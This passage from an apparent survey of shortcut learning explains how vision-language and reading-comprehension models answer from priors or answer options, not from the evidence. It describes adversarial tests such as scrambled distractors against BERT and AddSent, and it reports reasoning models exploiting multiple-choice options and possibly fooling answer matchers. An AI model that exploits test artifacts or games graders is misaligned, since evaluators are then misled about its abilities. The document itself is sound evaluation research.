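"White" is still the better answer, so the model does best in training by always answering "white", regardless of its detector's output. With two colours and equal accuracy on both, this holds whenever the usual answer's share exceeds the detector's accuracy. The table shows what happens if the proportions reverse after training.

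| Rule | 80% white (training) | 20% white (after the reversal) |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "white" | 80% | 20% |
| Follow the detector | 75% | 75% |
| Always say "black" | 20% | 80% |

A model that always answers "white" loses 60 points. Its answers ignore the image, even though it can tell white from black 75% of the time, because "white" was so common in training that always giving that answer was more accurate than relying on its detector.

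Accuracy can fall even when the model uses the image for half of its answers. Suppose that half of the photographs in the example are clear and half are murky, and that the detector is right on 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the murky ones, so its average is still 75%. The best rule in training is now to follow the detector on clear photographs and answer "white" on murky ones. This rule scores (95 + 80) / 2 = 87.5% in training and (95 + 20) / 2 = 57.5% after the reversal, a loss of 30 points.

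The actual results look more like this second case. SAN scores 9.01 points more than the question-only network on VQA v2, and its lead is the same on VQA-CP v2. MCB's lead grows from 16.7 to 20.4 points. The image added at least as much to these models' scores after the change as before, and their scores fell by about as much as the question-only network's. Average scores can't show how a model reached any single answer, but these do rule out the idea that the models made no use of the image.

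The example also suggests that a model with better vision should rely less on the prior, because following a detector that is right more than 80% of the time is more accurate than always answering "white". MCB, which uses stronger image features than SAN, fits this pattern: on the "other" questions it lost 11 points on v2, while SAN lost 22. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

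VQA-CP is harsher than the example in one respect. It moves whole groups of questions together, so the correct answer to a test question may never have been the agreed answer to a question of that type in training. To answer such a question correctly, a model must ignore a pattern that has almost no exceptions in its training data. Whether it should do so depends on what the model is for. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that future models should still fall back on priors, such as the sky usually being blue, when the visual evidence is weak.

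### Scoring well on VQA-CP without the image

The last row of the table above shows that a program can also do very well after the reversal without using the image, by always saying "black". Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a similar problem with VQA-CP, by then the standard shifted test for visual question answering.

"On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing: An Example of Goodhart's Law" identified three bad practices in research using VQA-CP. Most new methods relied, openly or not, on knowing that the usual answers for each question type were roughly reversed between training and testing. Many researchers also used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. This favours settings that happen to suit the reversal. When researchers checked that a method still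 worked on ordinary data, they usually retrained the model on VQA v2 first, so they were checking a different model.

To show how much a program could gain just by exploiting the reversal, Teney and colleagues wrote one that guesses. The program counts how often each answer goes with each question type in the training set, inverts the counts so that rare answers become likely, and draws an answer at random. The next table compares it with an ordinary guesser, a standard trained network, and the same network after they blocked its highest-scoring answer to every question. The last column gives the overall score on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, where the usual answers are still common.

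| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 10.44 | 37.62 |
| Random guesses, reversed | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| Standard network | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Standard network, top answer blocked | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |

The reversed guesser, which uses only the first few words of the question, beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. The highest scores among those methods were 72.78% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions. Its overall score was also slightly higher than GVQA's 31.30%, although it got almost none of the "other" questions right. Blocking the network's top answer nearly doubled its yes/no score, because its second choice on a yes/no question is normally the opposite answer.

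GVQA's 57.99% on yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2 may be no better than random guessing. On the original VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, ordinary random guesses score 65.55% on yes/no questions. They beat 50% because both answers to a question can earn credit. GVQA's score shows that it had largely stopped following the training pattern, but it is poor evidence that the model could check whether someone was wearing shorts.

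Retraining on VQA v2 hides this problem. The reversed guesser scores 64.11% on yes/no questions there, almost the same as the ordinary one, because there is little imbalance to reverse. Teney and colleagues showed the same effect with a more realistic method, in which they trained the network on extra copies of each question paired with a random photograph and penalised it for giving the original answer. With a strong penalty, the network scored 55.37% on the VQA-CP test set, above the best published result of 52.01%, but its score on questions held out from the training set fell by 10.5 points, from 64.73% to 54.24%. With retraining on VQA v2, the fall was only 2.7 points.

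They mainly recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of question, using a random 8,000 training questions as the ordinary test. In the worked example, this would distinguish the rule that follows the detector, which scores 75% both times, from the two rules that always give the same answer. They also advise researchers to focus on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess. When they trained and tested only on those, the random-photograph method with a moderate penalty raised the VQA-CP score by 2 points and lowered the ordinary score by 2.25. Most of the method's apparent benefit had come from the yes/no and number questions.

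Teney and colleagues recommend that future datasets test several kinds and degrees of shift, because VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's first words and its answer. The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) describes GQA-OOD as an improvement on VQA-CP. GQA-OOD follows part of Teney and colleagues' advice by comparing a model's accuracy on usual and unusual data.

### Images that contradict the expected answer

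Researchers test large vision-language models by guessing a model's usual answer to a question and showing it an image in which that answer is wrong. They do this because nobody can re-split the models' training data, which may include much of the public internet.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions, each paired with three images. One image agrees with the expected answer, and the other two, made with image generators, contradict it. For a question about the shape of a soccer ball, for example, one image shows a ring-shaped ball. A sentence before each question states a fact that points to the expected answer. Models must reply with a single word of their own.

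Without any image, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92% of the questions and never gave either of the other two. With the contradicting images, it was right 66.17% of the time. Since the text alone leads to almost no correct answers here, GPT-4o must have used the image in about two thirds of the cases. The highest-scoring model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70.00%, and people scored 98.33%. Without the misleading sentence, GPT-4o's score fell to 56.00%. Luo and colleagues suspect that the sentence helped by making clearer what the question was about.

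In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) got far lower scores by making small changes to familiar things. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has seven kinds of image: animals with an extra leg, altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, optical illusions, and grids of symbols in which one cell breaks the pattern. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

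All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered images and the grids, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the usual answers rather than the correct ones. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%. The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models could give the right number of legs for a puma, but not that they could count the legs in an image, since they could have answered from memory.

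The low scores could therefore mean that the models can't detect the change, or that they detect it but answer from memory anyway. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the images, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%. Recognising the familiar scene evidently made the expected answer more likely. But at least a quarter of the answers were now wrong in some other way, so weak counting is part of the problem too.

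They also examined the internals of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier trained on the output of its image encoder could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The full model did so only 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and gave the usual number of legs in 99.43% of cases. This resembles the worked example, in which a good detector's output never reaches the answer. The result calls for caution, though, because the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing that added the fifth leg, and because the full model told four rectangles from five only 65.52% of the time, even though rectangles have no usual number.

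Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to separate the two explanations by putting solved examples in the prompt. A few examples shouldn't teach a model to count legs if it can't, but they might lead a model that can count to do so. The tasks were counting animal legs, naming the colour of an animal or the shape of a traffic sign, and judging the direction or relative position of objects. Image generators produced both the ordinary images and the ones that contradicted the usual answer, so a difference in source couldn't explain the results.

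With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, improved by 27.2 points on the contradicting images and by 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. A version with 32 billion parameters gained 15.1 points on the contradicting images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Smaller versions gained less. Apparently, at least the larger models had much of the ability before seeing the examples.

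Bayes' rule offers a simple explanation for why the examples work. Wang and colleagues balanced the examples between ordinary and contradicting images where possible, so a model could infer that odd images were common and that the usual answers were less likely to be right. In the worked example, this is like moving from 80% white to 50% white, where following the detector becomes the best rule. It would also explain why the 235-billion-parameter model gained 29.4 points on contradicting images in the counting task but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. Vo and colleagues, however, found that example pictures of animals with extra legs didn't help o4-mini, which sometimes treated the answers supplied with them as possibly wrong.

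Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images the same and changed the text. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each of 540 images from existing benchmarks. All eleven models did worst on the questions that Gemini wrote from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%. They interpret such falls as a sign that models rely on the text. But the six open models they also tested without images got only 5–9% of the original questions right, so these models had little text-only accuracy to lose. The new questions may have been harder. Human reviewers also corrected 43% of the answers Gemini supplied with them.

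Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, avoided that difficulty by keeping the question the same as well. They asked four open models to locate items in 1,257 screenshots by choosing among four regions, and added a sentence that named an outdated, wrong location. This overturned 4.1–33.5% of previously correct answers, depending on the model and the wording, while an irrelevant sentence overturned only 1.5–3.7%. In 69–99% of the new errors, the model chose the location named in the sentence. The experiment shows that text can override correct visual judgements, but it doesn't measure how often a prior from training does so, because the expectation came from the prompt.

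All the tests with contradicting images described so far assume that every model expects the same answer. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that six models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time. They also object that many benchmarks show impossible things, which may confuse a model for other reasons. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about images of rare but possible scenes. In one image, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question asks what he wrote.

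Ma and colleagues first ask each model the question without the image and treat the reply as that model's expected answer. If the reply is correct, they drop the question for that model. This removed only 39 of the 4,500 questions for GPT-5.5, far fewer than random guessing would get right, so the wording evidently steers models strongly towards a wrong option. They then add the image and count how often the model keeps its first answer.

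| Model | Correct with the image | Kept its answer from before | Share of errors that were the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.94% | 26.01% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.00% | 28.64% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.87% | 30.44% | 89% |

The last column follows from the other two. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, only about a third would have matched the earlier answer. Expectations shape the errors, although a model that can't interpret the image might also fall back on its earlier answer.

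Ma and colleagues' overall figures are more encouraging than their conclusion that larger models aren't reliably better at resisting their own expectations. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the share of kept answers falls steadily from 63% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 37% for the 72-billion-parameter model. It also falls with size in the other open families, apart from a negligible rise between the two largest InternVL3 models.

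## Can multiple-choice reading tests be passed without reading?

A multiple-choice question always contains its own correct answer, next to the distractors. A model may be able to pick it out by comparing the options with each other, or with the words in the passage, without working out what the passage says. Si and colleagues looked for both kinds of shortcut in BERT. They used its larger version, which has 340 million parameters, and trained it on five datasets:

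- RACE has two parts, both with four options per question. RACE-M comes from middle-school exams and RACE-H, which is harder, from high-school exams.
- MCTest has short fictional stories by paid online workers, also with four options. It has a smaller part, MC160, and a larger one, MC500.
- MCScript and MCScript2.0 have passages about everyday activities and two options per question.
- DREAM has dialogues from English exams and three options per question.

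BERT receives the passage, the question and one option as a single text and scores that option. It repeats this for the other options and picks the one with the highest score.

### Scrambled words at test time

In one experiment, Si and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary questions and then added scrambled text to the test passages. In one MCScript passage, a person wakes to the sound of a newspaper landing on the driveway and sees that it is only 7:00. The question asks what time they wake up, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The researchers joined the question and the wrong option, shuffled the words and put the result at the end of the passage: "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?"

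The added words don't state anything, so the correct answer is still "seven o'clock". To make sure of this, Si and colleagues reshuffled any sequence that stayed too close to its original order or still contained a whole distractor. But the passage now contains all the pieces of "9:00 am", while it gives the correct time as "7:00", not "seven o'clock". A model that matches words would therefore tend to choose the wrong option.

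They adapted this attack from an earlier one on SQuAD that added readable sentences. They also altered the distractors, using either a random sentence from the passage or the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on four of the seven test sets, and its last column gives the average change across all seven as a percentage of the original score.

| Change to the test questions | MC160 | RACE-H | MCScript | DREAM | Average change |
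|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 62.8 | |
| Question and distractors added to the passage, scrambled | 32.1 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 42.0 | −49.5% |
| Passage sentence in place of each distractor, scrambled | 37.1 | 43.3 | 14.5 | 30.6 | −54.7% |
| Passage sentence added to each distractor, scrambled | 46.5 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 59.3 | −37.3% |
| Passage sentence added to each distractor, readable | 17.5 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 35.2 | −50.3% |
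| Correct answer in place of each distractor, scrambled | 68.8 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 41.2 | −27.4% |
| Correct answer added to each distractor, scrambled | 73.5 | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.1 | −8.2% |
| Correct answer added to each distractor, readable | 47.9 | 43.6 | 79.2 | 47.9 | −26.3% |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | |

Scrambled text at the end of the passage cut BERT's score by 49.5% on average. The loss is larger when only accuracy above chance is counted. On RACE-H, for example, the raw score fell by 46.7%, but above-chance accuracy fell by 76%, from 39.7 points to 9.5. On both MCScript datasets, BERT did worse than random guessing.

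The lowest score came from replacing each MCScript distractor with a scrambled sentence from the passage. BERT answered 14.5% of the questions correctly and chose the scrambled sentence for the rest. It would have scored about 50% if the scrambling had reduced it to guessing, and close to 100% if it had ruled out the scrambled sentences as nonsense. Some feature of those sentences must therefore have led BERT to choose them, most likely that every word in them also appears in the passage.

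Length is another possible cause, since MCScript answers average only four words and a passage sentence is usually longer. Always choosing the longest option scores 55.0% on MCScript, so learning to prefer long options could have helped BERT slightly. Si and colleagues conclude that length was not the main cause. However, for the attack that mixes a passage sentence into each distractor, they report correlations between the change in length and the change in accuracy of −0.64 on MCScript and −0.40 on RACE-M, which are too far from zero to rule length out.

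The table has better evidence against the idea that BERT favoured longer options. Mixing a passage sentence into a distractor makes a longer option than using the sentence alone, yet BERT chose the mixed options less often. It scored 29.9% on MCScript with the mixed options and 14.5% with the sentence alone. The words of the original distractor evidently helped BERT reject the option.

Si and colleagues show the same effect in one MCScript2.0 question about ordering pizza. They began with an empty distractor and added scrambled words one at a time. Adding "number", a word from the passage, raised the distractor's probability from 21% to 54%. Adding the next word, "counter", from the original distractor "at the counter", lowered it to 42%. After the last word, it was 90%.

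Accuracy rose in only one of the table's results, when Si and colleagues added the correct answer to each DREAM distractor and scrambled the words. It went from 62.8% to 76.1%, a relative increase of 21.1%. BERT rejected these options more easily than the ordinary distractors. With the same words in a readable order, its accuracy was only 47.9%, so word order alone made a difference of 28 points. The difference on MC160 was 26 points.

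This doesn't fit their conclusion that BERT cannot detect the correct word order. BERT seems to have used word order on DREAM and MCTest, and much less on MCScript, where the scrambled and readable versions gave similar scores. On MCScript, it could barely tell a correct answer from a scrambled copy, scoring 55.6%. Short answers make this test hard, though, because a one-word answer and its scrambled copy are identical.

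Si and colleagues write that people would still choose the correct answers under these attacks, but they do not report testing this with people. The claim is plausible for scrambled distractors, since a person could pick the only readable option without looking at the passage. Training did not reward BERT for following that rule, because all the options in its training data were readable.

The claim is less certain for the readable versions. One RACE-H question asks why a woman called Jenny stays at home, and the correct answer is "she doesn't have a job". Appending it to another option gives "she doesn't want to work she doesn't have a job", which might make some people hesitate.

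### Training without the passage

In the other experiment, Si and colleagues scrambled or removed parts of the training questions and then tested BERT on ordinary ones. The table gives the results for RACE-H and MCScript, with the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept. For RACE-H without passages or questions, that share is (45.3 − 25) / (64.7 − 25), or 51%.

| Training questions | RACE-H | Share kept | MCScript | Share kept |
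|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.7 | 100% | 87.7 | 100% |
| Scrambled passage | 56.6 | 80% | 86.5 | 97% |
| No question | 57.8 | 83% | 84.5 | 92% |
| No passage | 51.5 | 67% | 76.8 | 71% |
| No passage or question | 45.3 | 51% | 72.5 | 60% |

A model trained only on answer options kept more than half of its above-chance accuracy on both datasets. Scrambling the MCScript passages in training lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Accuracy fell further on some of the other datasets. On DREAM, BERT kept 46% of its above-chance accuracy after training on scrambled dialogues and 28% after training on options alone. On MC160, it kept only 14% after training on options alone, perhaps because 280 training questions, compared with more than 62,000 in RACE-H, are too few to reveal many regularities.

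Here, a BERT model that had trained without passages received them in the test, whereas an ordinary partial-input test would remove them from the test questions too. The passages may have helped the model, since BERT had already learned a good deal in pretraining about how words relate to each other. They may also have hindered it, because it had never been trained to answer questions from such long texts. The 51.5% on RACE-H is therefore not an estimate of how many questions a model can answer without the passage.

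The results show that a model can learn, from the training options alone, a rule that works well on the test questions. Si and colleagues also conclude that BERT doesn't need correct word order to do the task. But BERT was given readable text in pretraining and in the test, so the experiment shows only that it didn't need correct word order while learning the task.

### Deleting the question from the prompt

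Researchers can run a partial-input test on a large language model without retraining it by deleting part of the prompt. In a choices-only test, they give the model only the answer options. Most of these tests use benchmarks without passages, so they remove only the question.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models on three benchmarks with the questions removed: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common correct letter. LLaMA-2, with 70 billion parameters, did best on HellaSwag, scoring 58.5%, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language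 model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the benchmarks by giving them the questions with uninformative options. Either all four options were the correct answer, all four were blank, or there were no options, so a model could do well only by remembering the letter of the correct answer. The models hardly ever beat the baseline. The scores therefore did not come mainly from memorised letters, but the models may still have remembered the wording of some correct answers.

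The models might also have already preferred certain options, such as a famous name. To measure this, Balepur and colleagues showed each model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If the model accepted the correct option and one other, it got half a point, as if it had guessed between the two. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they seem to have compared the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time.

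In slides about the study, Balepur and colleagues give an example of such a comparison. The question asks for the values of *x* at which *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 is a multiple of 7, and the options are "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6". Someone who can't do the algebra might choose "2, 3" because it is the only option with two numbers. That answer is correct, since the expression equals 14 when *x* is 2 and 35 when *x* is 3.

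Some answers can be guessed from how often the options come up in ordinary text. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) describes a method that searches Wikipedia for the passages closest in meaning to all of a question's options combined. It matches each passage to the option it most resembles and chooses the option with the most passages. Without using the question, this method scored up to 9.0% above the random-guess baseline on factual exam and science questions. Correct answers tend to be more prominent concepts than the wrong options, so a model trained on ordinary text could favor them without having been trained on the test.

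### Inferring the missing question

Models can sometimes infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This usually gave about the same accuracy as answering from the options directly. Accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 cases when they replaced the model's question with a random one from the test set, so the models' own questions contained some useful information.

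They then examined the questions LLaMA-2 invented for ARC, taking 50 cases in which this procedure led to the correct answer and 50 in which it didn't. In 43 of the 50 correct cases, one of the options answered the invented question. Of those 43 questions, 18 (42%) had the same meaning as the original, and none had the same wording. In the incorrect cases, the model never recovered the original question.

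Inferring the question explains only part of the success, because in 32 of the 50 correct cases the model chose the correct answer without recovering the original question. It is also unclear how often a model infers the question without being asked to. The two methods overlapped only moderately in which questions they got right, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

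Current models can recover some specialised questions from their answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models only the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each attempt matched the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, recovered 26.8% of the questions, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna with 25.9%. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 9.3%.

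The models may have remembered the questions, since these benchmarks are public, or inferred them from distinctive options. Nananukul and Kejriwal say that their test can't distinguish between these explanations. With the full question and options, the models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct. This fits both explanations, but it could also be because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Every model answered more than half of all the questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them, so recalling whole questions probably accounts for a minority of the correct answers.

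Inferring the question from the answer options is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because it fails when someone asks a different question about the same options. This is true even though it takes knowledge and some skill, unlike choosing the longest option. A person who guesses from the options "spider, rabbit, hawk, grass" that the question is about plants cannot tell if it is actually about webs.

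### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might make them better at answering from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models with and without reasoning on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. Reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset when the models saw the full question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Given only the options, all the models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only score only slightly.

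The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they chose. The researchers took 180 ARC responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, half of them correct, and sorted them by the strategies they contained. In some, the model used a superficial cue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for what several had in common or guessed what the question was. Superficial cues were more common in the incorrect answers.

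On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose the correct option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. The 83% is much higher than the 42% for LLaMA-2, although the two figures come from different procedures. Some of the matches could again be due to the model having seen the questions in training.

Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. In one of the researchers' three checks, GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. This shows that the reasoning fits the answer, but a justification the model made up afterwards would fit it too.

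*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports a larger comparison, of 27 models on 15 benchmarks. When shown only the answer options, every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model, and Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 13 points above random guessing. The non-reasoning models also wrote out their reasoning in this test, so the reasoning models' lead probably comes more from their training or general capability than from the written reasoning.

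Raman and colleagues then added an option meaning "none of the above". On four-option questions, it replaced the correct answer a quarter of the time and a distractor otherwise. In the choices-only test, the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.63% to 5.29%. This suggests the reasoning models had relied on the correct answer being among the options. But they chose the new option 55.82% of the time, more than twice as often as it was correct, and often treated the question as a trick in their written reasoning. Some of the drop therefore comes from a new mistake that the added option introduced.

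### Training a model on the options

Training a model on a benchmark's options can reveal patterns that prompting does not, as it did in Brown and colleagues' tests on visual benchmarks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

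| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. After adjusting for the number of options, Raman and colleagues found that most models could exploit the options in MMLU-Pro less than those in MMLU. Chandak and colleagues found the opposite with their trained model. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score 10%. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score, these results are 0.19 and 0.34.

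The difference probably comes from the training. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, and these may share patterns of wording that a model can learn from examples but wouldn't use without them. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A low choices-only score from a prompted model is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's options are free of cues.

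Repairing a benchmark can fail to remove shortcuts in the answer options. GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag questions intended to fix that benchmark's faults. Given only the answer options, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a trained model scores higher.

A single question is easier to repair when the cue is visible. In one ARC question in the study by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, the options for demonstrating a heat-releasing reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

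In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check while building PoVisLE, a benchmark of questions about images related to Polish culture and language. They gave eleven models the image and the options without the question, and reviewed any item that the models got right more than about 60% of the time. The revisions included writing more plausible distractors, adding options and removing the options altogether.

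### How much do the options help when the question is there?

A model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it also has the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions from existing commonsense datasets, selected to expose models that rely too heavily on the options. They found no sign of such reliance in twelve models given both the question and the options. They conclude that exploiting the options is not the only reason models rank highly on multiple-choice leaderboards.

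The options may still raise a model's score in other ways. Raman and colleagues estimated by how much. Suppose a model answers a share *F* of the questions correctly without options. If it guesses on the rest once it sees *k* options, its expected score is

*F* + (1 − *F*) / *k*.

They call any accuracy above this level exploitation. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 77.34% of questions correctly without options, so its expected score is 83.0% if it guesses the rest at random from four options. Nearly all the reasoning models scored over 90% with options, so most of them gained more than lucky guesses can explain. One possible reason is that a model works out an answer and then picks the closest option. This accounted for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with the options.

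The medical tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal allow the same calculation for more recent models. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Guessing among four options on the questions missed without them would have raised the lower score to 50.9 + 49.1/4 = 63.2%, still 19 points below the score with options.

Some of this gain may not be "exploitation". A model can test each option, which may be a legitimate way to solve a problem. Options also show what kind of answer is expected. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions when they kept only those that were specific enough without options and had a single answer. Without the options, models will get some of the vaguer questions wrong even if they know the subject.

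Raman and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks one without further reasoning. This works for models that can answer immediately. Many reasoning models can't, so they may still reason about the options.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the options from the test. The model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model, given the question and the correct answer, then decides whether the written answer means the same thing as the correct one. This differs from the common practice of asking a language model to judge an answer without giving it the correct one.

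They first tried this on difficult questions from MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can check written answers reliably. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the program on answers by Qwen2.5-7B, using Scott's pi:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

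| Way of grading | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without the correct one | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the answer to the correct one | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer to the correct one | 0.98 |

In 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model answered correctly with the options but incorrectly without them. Even a very small model did well at answer matching, while a far larger one was much less reliable when it had no correct answer to compare with.

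Chandak and colleagues graded 800 responses by hand for questions with answers in words, and kept only the questions that two people agreed were specific and had a single answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Small Qwen3 models agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other.

The format also affected how models ranked. On the remaining MMLU-Pro questions, Gemma-3 27B ranked considerably lower with answer matching than with multiple choice, while some of OpenAI's smaller models moved up. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by over 20% with answer matching and the best model got about 60%, so models still had room to improve on a benchmark that had looked nearly solved. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they were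 given options.

Answer matching can mark a good answer wrong if a question has several good answers and the benchmark lists only one, and it doesn't suit tasks such as translation or summarising. The questions left after filtering were also more often about science and mathematics than the original set. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Such answers could become a problem if developers start training models to score well on these tests.

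Removing the answer options does not show whether a model understands the passage. A model could still answer some MCScript questions from general knowledge, or find an answer by looking for the question's words in the passage. To find out whether a model needs the passage, researchers would still have to withhold it or change what it says.

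## Do models that find the answer in a passage rely on word matching?

In span extraction, the answer is a stretch of words in the passage, so a model has no answer options to compare. It can still take a shortcut by finding the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question and returning a phrase of the right kind from it, such as a date if the question begins with "when".

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give an example from SQuAD. The question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" One sentence of the passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and another lists three examples with years in brackets. The rule works like this:

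1. "When" asks for a time, which leaves three candidates: 1677–1683, 1677–1696 and 1688–1692.
2. The first follows the words "Krasinski Palace", the second "Wilanow Palace" and the third "St. Kazimierz Church".
3. Only the third name is in the question, so return 1688–1692.

The answer is correct, but none of these steps shows that the years refer to building work. A reader would learn that from the other sentence.

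Weissenborn and colleagues designed two systems with this rule in mind. The simpler one scores each candidate by its type and by the question words near it, and gets an F1 of 56.2% on SQuAD. The other, FastQA, is a neural network that reads the passage in order. A plain version of the network had an F1 of 58.2%, which rose to 71.8% when the researchers added an input marking which passage words also appear in the question. The finished FastQA scored 77.1% on the test set, just below the 77.9% of the best rival single model at the time.

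They then checked a sample of FastQA's answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and applying it too simply explained about 35 of 55 errors. One error was on a question about the date of Fresno's record low temperature, where the passage also gave the date of the record high. The errors are better evidence that the model relied on the rule than the correct answers are, since a model that understood the passages would also have got those 44 questions right. A stronger test needs passages in which word matching and reading lead to different answers.

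### Adding a sentence that resembles the question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, created such passages by adding a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. Their AddSent method has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and other nouns and adjectives with their opposites. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
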